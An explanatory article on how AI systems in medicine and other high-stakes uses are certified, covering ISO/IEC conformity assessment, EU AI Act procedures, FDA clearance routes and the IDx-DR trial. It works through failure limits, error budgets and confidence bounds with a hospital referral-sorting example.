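# Safety Certification of AI Systems in High-Stakes Deployments: What Regulators Require and What Statistics Can Show

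## What does a safety certificate for an AI system attest?

A safety certificate for an AI system is a document in which a named party attests, on stated evidence, that the system or its maker meets stated requirements. Broadly, the term covers a regulator's clearance of a medical device, a manufacturer's declaration that its product complies with European law, an auditor's certificate for a software company, and a bank risk committee's memo approving a credit model. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and carmakers often need such a document before they can use an AI system for decisions that may injure people or cost them money. The documents differ a good deal in who signs them and what the signature covers, and many contain nothing about how often the system goes wrong.

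### Who attests

The international standard ISO/IEC (2020) defines conformity assessment as the procedure that shows whether something meets specified requirements, and an attestation as the statement that follows if it does. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. Under this definition, if the requirement is to have a testing procedure, a company that has one meets the requirement in full, even if its system fails one time in five.

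ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interest in the result. A company that assesses its own product makes a first-party assessment, and the statement it issues is called a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the company hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. A customer makes a second-party assessment. An assessor who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user makes a third-party assessment, and only this assessor's statement is a certification in the strict sense. Regulators fit the scheme a little awkwardly. ISO/IEC group those who enforce consumer protection law with customers, because they represent users' interests. None of these statements by itself gives anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

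One organisation can hold two of these positions at once. A hospital that tests a program before buying it acts as a customer. Once it connects the program to its own records, writes instructions for it and decides which staff check the output, the hospital is also the provider of the resulting service. Its internal approval of that service is a declaration about its own work, even if the program has an independent certificate.

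### What the statement covers

Most certificates for AI concern an organisation's management system, a development process, a product's measured performance, or an argument that combines them.

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work with AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for it. In *ISO 42001 2023 Certificate* (2026), the certification body LRQA approves a management system "governing ANS's role as an AI User, of Third Party AI Tools". ANS Group is a company in Manchester, and the tools include Copilot. Because the certificate is about ANS, a customer can infer that auditors looked at how ANS governs its use of Copilot, but not how often Copilot gives ANS a wrong answer.

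Developers hold the same kind of certificate. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described its own as independent validation of a "comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It lists testing and monitoring among the elements of that framework but gives no failure rate for any model. To prevent confusion with product certification, ISO/IEC (2025) require every such certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reports that people still often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, and expresses doubt that they would satisfy laws that call for the certification of a specific AI system.

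A statement about a development process is more closely tied to the product. In one of the EU's standard procedures, a notified body (an organisation that an EU member state designates for third-party assessments) attests, roughly, that it has assessed the quality system under which the manufacturer designs, builds and inspects the product. The records behind this statement are process evidence, which shows how people built and managed a system, whereas performance evidence shows how often the system fails.

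Assessors of medical software have long preferred process evidence, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out their reasoning. Because nobody can test software exhaustively, it argues, checks on the finished product give too little assurance, and the only way to ensure safety is to assess whether the manufacturer develops and monitors the software with state-of-the-art processes. Exhaustive testing is indeed impossible, but the conclusion is too strong, because a random sample of cases can put an upper limit on the failure rate without covering every possible input. Sampling can easily miss a rare fault, however, and it does not explain why a fault occurs. Design reviews and careful engineering records help with both problems, so assessors have good reason to use process evidence alongside product testing, but not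 to rely on it alone.

One example of a claim about measured performance concerns IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. According to the University of Iowa's summary of its trial (2018), the program correctly identified 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity (the share of diseased people whom a test finds) of 87%. For a later version, a copy of the FDA record published by Innolitics (2022) gives a sensitivity of 87.69%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.24% to 91.95%. That version therefore misses about 12% of the people it should find, and the data are compatible with nearly 18%. These figures don't establish whether missing 18% would be acceptable. The acceptance criterion in the record is substantial equivalence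 to an earlier version of the program.

The last kind of attestation is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a hospital might argue that its system is acceptably safe for sorting referrals because it missed few urgent cases in testing and a nurse rereads every referral it marks as routine. Whoever writes the safety case decides whether to replace "few" with a number. Both process and performance evidence can support the argument.

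### The vocabulary of failure, in one hospital

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to sort 200,000 referrals a year into urgent and routine. A failure is an urgent case that the system marks routine, so that the patient waits in the wrong queue. The hospital is prepared to accept one failure per 1,000 referrals. The opposite mistake, a routine case marked urgent, costs clinic time but does not count as a failure here. (A system that marked every letter urgent would never fail, and would be useless.)

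The *failure rate* is the share of cases in which the system fails. The *failure limit*, written τ, is the highest failure rate at which the deployment counts as acceptable, here 0.001. Multiplying the limit by the number of cases gives the *error budget*, the amount of failure the deployment may have over a stated period and scope:

0.001 × 200,000 = 200 failures a year.

Nobody can observe the true failure rate directly. The hospital can only count failures, and the count varies by chance. A system whose true rate was exactly at the limit would produce more than 200 failures in nearly half of all years, and a system that is worse than the limit can do well on a test by chance. The *certification error*, written α, is the highest probability the hospital will allow of a test certifying a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit.

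To control α, a tester calculates an *upper confidence bound*, a figure that lies above the true failure rate with a stated probability, such as 95%. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the limit. With a 95% bound, α is 5%.

A worked case comes from deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a theoretical paper on how regulators could state and enforce failure rates. With a limit of 5%, a certification error of 2.5% and a test of 400 cases, a system passes if it fails no more than 11 times. Eleven in 400 is 2.75%, only a little over half the limit. The gap is the allowance for luck, and it is wide because the test is small. The hospital's limit is fifty times stricter, and a test for it needs far more cases. (deVadoss uses "error budget" for an allowance of false certifications, which is a different quantity from the hospital's 200 failures.)

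### Failures per what?

"One failure per 1,000" means little until someone names the denominator. Suppose that one referral in ten is urgent, which makes 20,000 a year. If the system uses up its whole budget, it fails once per 1,000 referrals and once per 100 *urgent* referrals. Both figures describe the same 200 patients. The rate per referral is handy for budgeting, since it converts directly into a yearly count. A patient with an urgent condition has more reason to care about the rate per urgent referral, and that one depends heavily on how common urgent cases are:

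| Urgent share of referrals | Urgent referrals a year | Failures allowed | Urgent patients missed if the budget is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| 2% | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 200 | 100% |

In the bottom row, the system could miss every urgent patient by marking every letter routine and still stay within its limit. No hospital would accept that, so a limit on misses per referral needs either a known share of urgent cases or a second limit on misses per urgent referral.

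The retinopathy trial has the same ambiguity with real patients. IDx-DR missed 25 people, which is 12.6% of the 198 who had the disease but 3.1% of the 819 participants with complete results. About a quarter of those participants had the disease. In a clinic where one person in twenty had it, the same sensitivity would mean missing about 0.6% of everyone screened, even though the program would be no better at finding disease. By the University of Iowa's figures, 852 participants had a reference diagnosis from expert readers, but the program gave a result for only 819 of them, so neither rate includes the other 33. Little harm follows if a specialist then examines such patients, but if the clinic sends them home, some may be uncounted failures.

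The *case mix*, the proportions in which a deployment meets different kinds of input, moves the rate as well. Suppose the hospital's system fails on 0.4 of every 1,000 typed letters and on 4 of every 1,000 handwritten ones. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares. With 90% typed letters it is

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.76 per 1,000,

or 152 failures a year, inside the budget. If the typed share is 70%, the rate is 1.48 per 1,000 and the hospital can expect 296 failures. The software is identical in both cases. A test on the first mix would give an honest result that is wrong for the second.

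### A score belongs to a model, a failure rate to a deployment

AI developers usually report performance as benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test tasks. Such a score describes a model under one test protocol, as deVadoss points out, but a regulatory obligation applies to a deployment. A deployment consists of the model, its instructions, tools, memory, resource limits and fallback, and the rule that decides when the system acts. The fallback, usually a person, handles cases when the AI system is withdrawn or declines to decide.

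In the hospital, nearly every item on that list can change the number of missed patients even if the model stays the same. An instruction to mark doubtful letters urgent will lower the failure rate and lengthen the urgent queue. A tool that looks up earlier test results may reveal an urgent case that the letter alone does not, or may retrieve the wrong patient's file. Nurses who reread the routine pile in the morning catch some failures before they do harm, but they catch fewer once they have learned to trust the system. A high score on a medical benchmark is a decent reason to shortlist a model, but it doesn't show whether the hospital will stay under 200.

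Medical regulators already tie performance claims at least partly to the setting in which a system is used. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400, and for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The 87% figure therefore applies to the program when used with that camera and in that population, and a clinic with a different camera can't assume it will get the same result.

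deVadoss would go further and make the certificate itself a statistical claim: a failure rate under a declared case mix, at a declared level of confidence, within a declared scope, until a declared expiry date. The claim would hold for one frozen configuration, so a new model version or a rewritten instruction would end it. The paper's experiments are all simulations, and no real system has gone through the scheme in them, so it is best read as a specification for a document that someone could issue.

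The standard vocabulary allows for such a document. ISO/IEC include claims among the things an assessor can assess, and they distinguish two ways of assessing them. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, such as "The system missed 9 of 20,000 test referrals." Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, such as "The system will miss no more than one in 1,000 of next year's referrals." The hospital needs the second kind of claim. The question for each regime that governs AI in high-stakes work is therefore whether its certificates contain, or could contain, any claim about failure rates.

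## What must be shown under the EU AI Act?

The 2024 EU AI Act regulates AI much as older European laws regulate lifts and toys. Before selling a risky product, the maker must show that it meets certain requirements. For AI, these include testing against "probabilistic thresholds" and declaring a level of accuracy. The Act sets no threshold or confidence level, though these requirements resemble a demand for a failure rate. For most uses, the provider chooses the threshold, runs the test and signs the result.

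### Which systems, and from when

These duties cover only high-risk AI. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, public services and law enforcement. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. A program that sorts hospital referrals by urgency would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

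No provider has to comply with these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The main reasons in its preamble are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

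A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A supplier that sells its first referral sorter in July 2028 could therefore sell identical copies in 2035 with no assessment under the Act, although medical device law would still apply. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

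Some product makers may never face the full set of duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does. In those cases, it may limit the Act's requirements, including those on testing and accuracy. Carmakers are outside the Act's procedures. Vehicles belong to a group of products that will instead face similar requirements through changes to their own sector's laws. The Omnibus added machinery to this group.

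### Who assesses, and who signs

Whichever procedure applies, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and puts the CE mark on the system. The procedures differ in whether anyone else examines the system first. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online edition of the Act, sets out the options, but the Omnibus has since rewritten the part on regulated products.

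For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical file and arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, without a notified body. This procedure is called internal control (Annex VI), and it applies to companies that sell software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. In ISO/IEC's terms, the provider's declaration is a first-party statement, not a certification. The Commission can later require notified bodies for these uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

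A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has followed only part of a standard, it must use a notified body of its choice. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority (a public body that checks products on sale) acts as the notified body.

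Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. It can also test the AI system itself.

The provider of a regulated product follows the procedure in the product's own law and adds the Act's requirements to it. The same procedure applies to a system that is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list, as a program that ranks emergency patients might be. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option, but only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system.

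| System | Who assesses it | What results | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | Provider's declaration | No end date |
| Biometrics, standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Declaration, plus a certificate if a notified body took part | Certificate: up to four years |
| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body | Declaration and certificate | Certificate: up to four years |
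| Regulated products | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body | Declaration, usually with a certificate | Certificate: up to five years |

The European Commission's *Article 44* sets time limits for certificates. A notified body can extend a certificate only after a new assessment. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw one early if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time. Assessment by internal control has no expiry date because it produces no certificate.

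On every route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, the changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This rule is much looser than deVadoss's scheme, which covers only a frozen configuration.

None of these documents is about a particular deployment. A hospital that buys a referral sorter does not have to sign anything under Article 43 unless it becomes the provider. It would become the provider if it turned a general-purpose AI system into a referral sorter. The original provider of that system would then have to give the hospital documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

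### What the procedures can miss

Four staff members of Germany's national accreditation body, which vets the organisations that carry out assessments, examine these routes in detail in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). They argue that an assessment of AI has to cover the organisation behind the system as well as the system itself, and has to continue while the system is in use. They reason that a system that keeps learning can get worse after the inspection, and that a one-time examination of a black box cannot show how it will behave. Much therefore depends on how the provider responds when something unexpected happens.

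By that standard the notified-body procedure does fairly well, because it includes surveillance of the quality system, which in turn includes monitoring data from deployers. Internal control does badly, because the provider checks its quality system and monitoring arrangements once, and Annex VI provides for no surveillance afterwards. This is a large gap, since nearly all Annex III uses go through internal control.

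The argument is most convincing on the need for continued checks. For example, a one-time check would miss a later rise in handwritten letters, which could put the hospital over its budget even if the software stayed the same. The point about black boxes is weaker, because random sampling also works on an opaque system. Opacity is therefore at least as good a reason to test more as to audit the company.

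Part of the critique no longer applies to regulated products. Under the original Act, some product laws allowed procedures without an outside audit of the quality system. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus added the audit but, as Jacobs and colleagues noticed, dropped the clauses on examining the AI system itself, so some products could have passed on an audit of the organisation alone. A week after their article came out, the Official Journal published the final text, which requires both the audit and the examination of the AI system, along with surveillance.

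The Act's definition of high-risk has a gap. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even some in the highest risk class. A product that needs no third-party assessment isn't high-risk under the Act's product route, so the duties on testing and accuracy don't apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions where a mistake could kill the patient. They call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make. They also warn providers that a CE mark does not protect them from product liability.

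### What the provider must measure

Even the most thorough of these procedures only checks a system against the Act's requirements, which are vague about numbers. The European Commission's *Article 9* comes closest to a statistical rule. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. Because the provider must set these in advance, it can't wait for the results and then choose the metric that makes them look best.

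"Probabilistic" is harder to interpret. It could mean a limit on a rate, such as one failure per 1,000 referrals, or a limit that the provider must show is met with some stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose that a supplier tests the hospital's system on 1,000 referrals and finds one failure. The system passes on the first reading, because its observed failure rate is exactly the limit, but it fails on the second, because the 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.7 per 1,000. At that rate there would be almost 950 failures a year, against a limit of 200. Article 9 doesn't settle which reading is right, and it doesn't stop the supplier from setting the threshold at five per 1,000 beforehand and calling that appropriate.

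The same article requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence does not specify who makes this judgment or on what scale, but under internal control the provider makes it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare this level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. In its request for standards, the Commission explains accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). A provider can therefore declare sensitivity, a failure rate or a composite score. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, it was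 still uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

More detail goes into the technical file, which notified bodies and authorities can read. Under Annex IV, the provider must list its metrics, justify them, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the particular groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used. The group figures can reveal a lot. Suppose that 5% of the hospital's referrals concern patients whose letters have been through a translation program, and that the system fails on 5 in 1,000 of those but only 0.7 in 1,000 of the rest. The expected failures are

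10,000 × 0.005 + 190,000 × 0.0007 = 50 + 133 = 183 a year,

which is within the budget, although the first group does about seven times worse. If the provider treats those patients as a relevant group, the file will show the difference. The Act sets no limit on how large it may be.

After sale, the provider must collect and analyse performance data under a written monitoring plan (Article 72), and the deployer must follow the instructions and monitor the system in use (Article 26). The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Neither article sets a number of failures at which somebody has to act, and the hospital could use up its 200 failures by June without crossing any numerical threshold in the Act.

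The robustness requirement is vaguer than the accuracy requirement. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. No test can show that a system is as resilient as possible, because the phrase has no pass mark. The wording also fits poorly with a very common cause of trouble, a change in the mix of cases. Handwritten letters, for example, are ordinary input even when they become more frequent, not errors or faults. An authority could perhaps rely on the article's requirement that systems "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but it would have to decide for itself how much variation is too much.

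### Four choices inside "accuracy"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that there is no one obvious way to define "accuracy", which makes it matter more that the Act leaves the definition to the provider. Every evaluation depends on decisions about which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what result is good enough. Each decision involves a judgement about whose harm counts for how much. The paper's running example is melanoma, a dangerous and fairly rare skin cancer.

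They begin with an app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have a melanoma, a program that tells everybody they are healthy is also right 99.8% of the time. (The headline they cite was about accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which probably means the share of all-clears that are correct. The useless program scores 99.8% on that too.)

Plain accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad. The hospital's case shows how much this can hide. Take two systems that each make 6,000 mistakes on 200,000 referrals, so that both are 97% accurate:

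| | Urgent cases marked routine | Routine cases marked urgent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 5,800 | 97% |
| System B | 5,800 | 200 | 97% |

System A just meets the hospital's limit, and System B exceeds it by a factor of 29. Both suppliers could truthfully declare the same figure in their instructions for use.

A developer might try to fix this with precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, another name for sensitivity. Developers often merge the two into a single F1 score. If 20,000 of the referrals are urgent, System A scores 0.87 and System B 0.83, so they look almost equally good. A weighted version of the score can favour recall, but recall's importance doesn't rise in proportion to the weight, so an auditor can't easily work out how much importance the developer gave to missed patients. Reporting the metrics separately is more transparent, as Uberti-Bona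 Marin and colleagues say, but the developer then has to decide how good each one must be.

The test cases should resemble the people on whom the system will be used, because melanoma looks different in different populations. A developer needs a very large dataset to match the proportions of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once. With a smaller one, the developer may match each characteristic separately and still have too few Black women, for example, to notice that the system fails them. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the measured performance will be too high.

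According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, machine learning practitioners usually estimate the uncertainty of a test result by bootstrapping, in which the tester draws many new test sets from the original one and sees how much the score varies. This works badly when failures are rare. If a test of 2,000 referrals contains no failure, every redrawn set contains none either, and the method gives an uncertainty of zero. But the 95% upper confidence bound for the same test is 1.5 failures per 1,000, which is above the hospital's limit. A provider could follow common practice and report a perfect score with no margin of error without having shown that the system's failure rate is within that limit.

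The last decision is where to set the pass mark. The natural starting point is to compare the system with people, but that could mean the average dermatologist or the best one. The pass mark also depends on the system's job. If the program replaces the yearly check-ups that dermatologists give to high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to do better than the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, less may be enough. They also ask how much of the uncertainty range must lie on the right side of the pass mark, which amounts to choosing a confidence level. The Act leaves that choice to the provider, as it does the other decisions.

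### The state of the standards

European product laws usually leave such details to harmonised standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once it has been cited in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. It changes rather little about how to show a failure rate, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a standard that "changes everything". It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Compliance with the standard is process evidence and creates no presumption that a system is accurate enough.

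A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-2, deals with accuracy. It is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. CEN-CENELEC still listed it as under drafting in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will set acceptable error rates, because European standards bodies tend to avoid questions of value and experts don't agree on thresholds across so many fields. They expect the standard to help providers follow a procedure but leave the hard choices to the providers.

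Providers probably can't rely on a presumption of compliance yet. CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as "harmonized", but their announcement mentions no citation in the Official Journal, and in July 2026 Jacobs and colleagues still described the standards the Commission had requested as pending. This matters most for providers of biometric systems, who must go to a notified body instead of using internal control if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications for accuracy and the Act's other requirements for the system.

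### Why the wording is open

The Act sets no numerical thresholds, by design. European product laws state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical means to standards, partly so that the law doesn't go out of date as technology changes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, despite their criticism, think the accuracy requirement has to be open-ended because, given the range of high-risk uses, "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". This seems right. One failure per 1,000 may be a sensible limit for referrals that a nurse will reread, but it would be far too many for a lift door that closes thousands of times a week.

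The Commission's own guide to product law expects requirements to be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. An open term like "appropriate" hardly meets that expectation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that this open approach has worked in many traditional product sectors, but that AI's statistical behaviour and dependence on context make it much harder to say what is good enough.

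The case for open wording also covers less than it may seem to. It explains why the Act has no failure limit, but not why the Act has no rule about confidence. A law could let each provider choose its own limit and still require it to state how many cases it tested, how many failures it found and what upper confidence bound follows. That rule would work equally well for skin cancer and for job applications. (Whether regulators should adopt one is a separate debate, since testing has costs.)

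Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or case law that define "appropriate". Once the duties apply, a market surveillance authority will be able to challenge a provider's choice, and a court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a hospital will have to ask the provider whether a declared accuracy of 99.9% is based on 1,000 test referrals or 100,000, because Article 15 only requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metric.

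## What evidence do medical device regulators accept?

For most uses on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, a provider can start selling a system without showing its test results to anyone outside the company. American law is stricter about medical devices. Unless a device is exempt, its maker must submit evidence to the FDA and wait for a decision before selling it. The agency has authorised at least one AI system after a trial with numerical goals set in advance. Most makers of AI devices don't have to run such a trial, because they only need to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

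### Three routes to the market

Premarket approval, the most demanding route, typically applies to devices that pose a substantial risk of injury or illness. The maker must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk, and it also requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Clearance under 510(k) is for a device that resembles one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The maker must show, roughly, that the two devices have the same purpose and that any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

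Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list up to July 2023. Of these, 668 had used 510(k), 20 De Novo and 3 premarket approval.

Substantial equivalence is a comparison, so it can't show that a device stays within an absolute failure limit. Suppose an earlier referral sorter wrongly marks 3 in every 1,000 referrals as routine. A new sorter with the same error rate could be equivalent to it and still cause 600 failures a year in a hospital that handles 200,000 referrals and accepts at most 200 failures. Lin and colleagues warn that small added risks can accumulate over generations of devices. If each new device failed 10% more often than its predicate and still passed, the fifth successor would fail 61% more often than the original.

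The predicate doesn't have to use AI. The FDA's draft guidance for makers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), confirms that an AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI doesn't raise different safety questions. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices without AI, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) points out that a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can also serve as a predicate.

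### The IDx-DR trial

A comparison is much more useful if the predicate's performance was measured well, as it was for IDx-DR, the retinal screening program. IDx-DR had no predicate itself, and the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. "Autonomous" means that no doctor reads the photographs before the patient gets a result, so the maker had to show how well the program performs by itself.

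The primary report, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy, enrolled at primary care clinics. Clinic staff trained under a standard protocol operated the program. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The designers had set goals for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly clears). They also measured imageability, the share of participants whose photographs were good enough for the program to give a result.

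| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Imageability | | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

According to the trial report, the program exceeded all its goals. It clearly did for specificity, because even the lower end of the interval is well above the goal of 82.5%. Sensitivity is less clear, because the result is above the goal of 85% but the interval extends down to 81.8%. Whatever formal test the trial used, it cannot have required the whole interval to lie above the goal.

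A program has to find at least 169 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease for its observed sensitivity to be above 85%, and at least 179 for the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 85%. IDx-DR found 173, so it would pass if the first were required but not if the second were.

If a program passes whenever its observed sensitivity reaches the 85% goal, one with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass almost half the time. If 85% were the minimum acceptable sensitivity, the chance of wrongly certifying a program could therefore be nearly 50%. The rule is still useful, because a program with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass only about 3% of the time. The trial is good evidence that IDx-DR's sensitivity is above 80%, but much weaker evidence that it is above 85%, so clinics should not treat 85% as a guaranteed minimum.

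Still, the trial is much better evidence than an accuracy figure with no stated sample. Its designers chose the goals beforehand and published the intervals, so outsiders can check how strong a claim the result supports.

Other makers of retinal screening programs have also run prospective trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne et al., 2026) reports three for a rival system, with more than 1,200 patients in all. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a successor to IDx-DR for a cheaper handheld camera, funded a trial at eight primary care sites in 2023. The FDA advised on its endpoints and statistical tests, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The investigators began enrolling participants on 3 March but did not publicly register the endpoints and tests until 29 March. Registering them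 before enrolling anyone would have been stronger evidence that the investigators chose them without seeing any data.

### The draft guidance

There is no general pass mark for other AI devices. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance describes the evidence a maker should submit, including risk assessment, data management, validation and a plan for monitoring performance. How much testing a device needs depends on its risk. The agency encourages makers to discuss their plans with it early, particularly if they intend to use novel validation methods. A maker and its reviewers can therefore agree on acceptance criteria that apply only to that maker's device.

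The draft also recommends evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. This is hard to show with a trial of ordinary size. In the IDx-DR trial, 28.6% of participants were African American. If the disease was equally common in every group, about 57 of the 198 people who had it were African American. If the program had found 50 of those 57, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would have run from about 77% to 94%. With an interval that wide, a serious disadvantage for the group could easily go unnoticed.

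These recommendations are not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" indicates a recommendation, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. Even the final version will not require makers to meet a particular failure limit or confidence level. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, although the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

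### Authorising updates in advance

An authorisation covers the device that the maker submitted, which is a problem if the maker plans to retrain the software every few months. To address this, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, specifying which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new submission. The EU AI Act makes a similar allowance for planned changes.

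The FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA later issued draft and final guidance.

In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultant who helps makers obtain clearance compares these plans to writing software tests first and "getting your tests pre-approved". A plan's value depends on its tests. The supplier of the hospital's sorter might promise to release a retrained version only if it fails on no more than 12 of 20,000 fresh referrals. At 12 failures, the observed rate would be 0.6 per 1,000, with a 95% upper confidence bound just under the limit of 1 per 1,000. This would be a real statistical commitment, although every retest would give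 a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If the supplier promised only that new versions would perform "comparably", the failure rate could rise slightly with each update, as it can across generations of 510(k) devices.

### Audits of the public record

Few AI devices have a public record as informative as that of IDx-DR. The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision on each device. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for their 691 devices and found that only 323 (46.7%) gave a sample size, while 24% reported sensitivity and 22% reported specificity. Six devices had data from randomised trials.

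Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. This is only a rough guide to the size of the tests, because the figure is described as a training sample in the article's abstract but as a number of participants in its results section. A test of 300 cases is far too small to show that a system meets a strict limit. If the hospital's sorter made no mistakes in 300 referrals, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 1%, ten times the limit. If only 30 of the 300 were urgent, a perfect result would not rule out a miss rate above 9% for urgent cases.

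Reporting of assessments for bias between demographic groups has improved, from 2.5% of earlier devices to 19% of those cleared since 2021. But the share of devices with reported results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Windecker and colleagues did a similar audit of 903 devices listed up to August 2024 and found a clinical performance study for 505 (55.9%). For another 218, the maker stated in the documents that it had done no such study, and the documents for the rest included no statement either way. Fewer than a third of the 505 had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results by age. For about half of the 505, the documents did not specify whether the study was retrospective, prospective or randomised.

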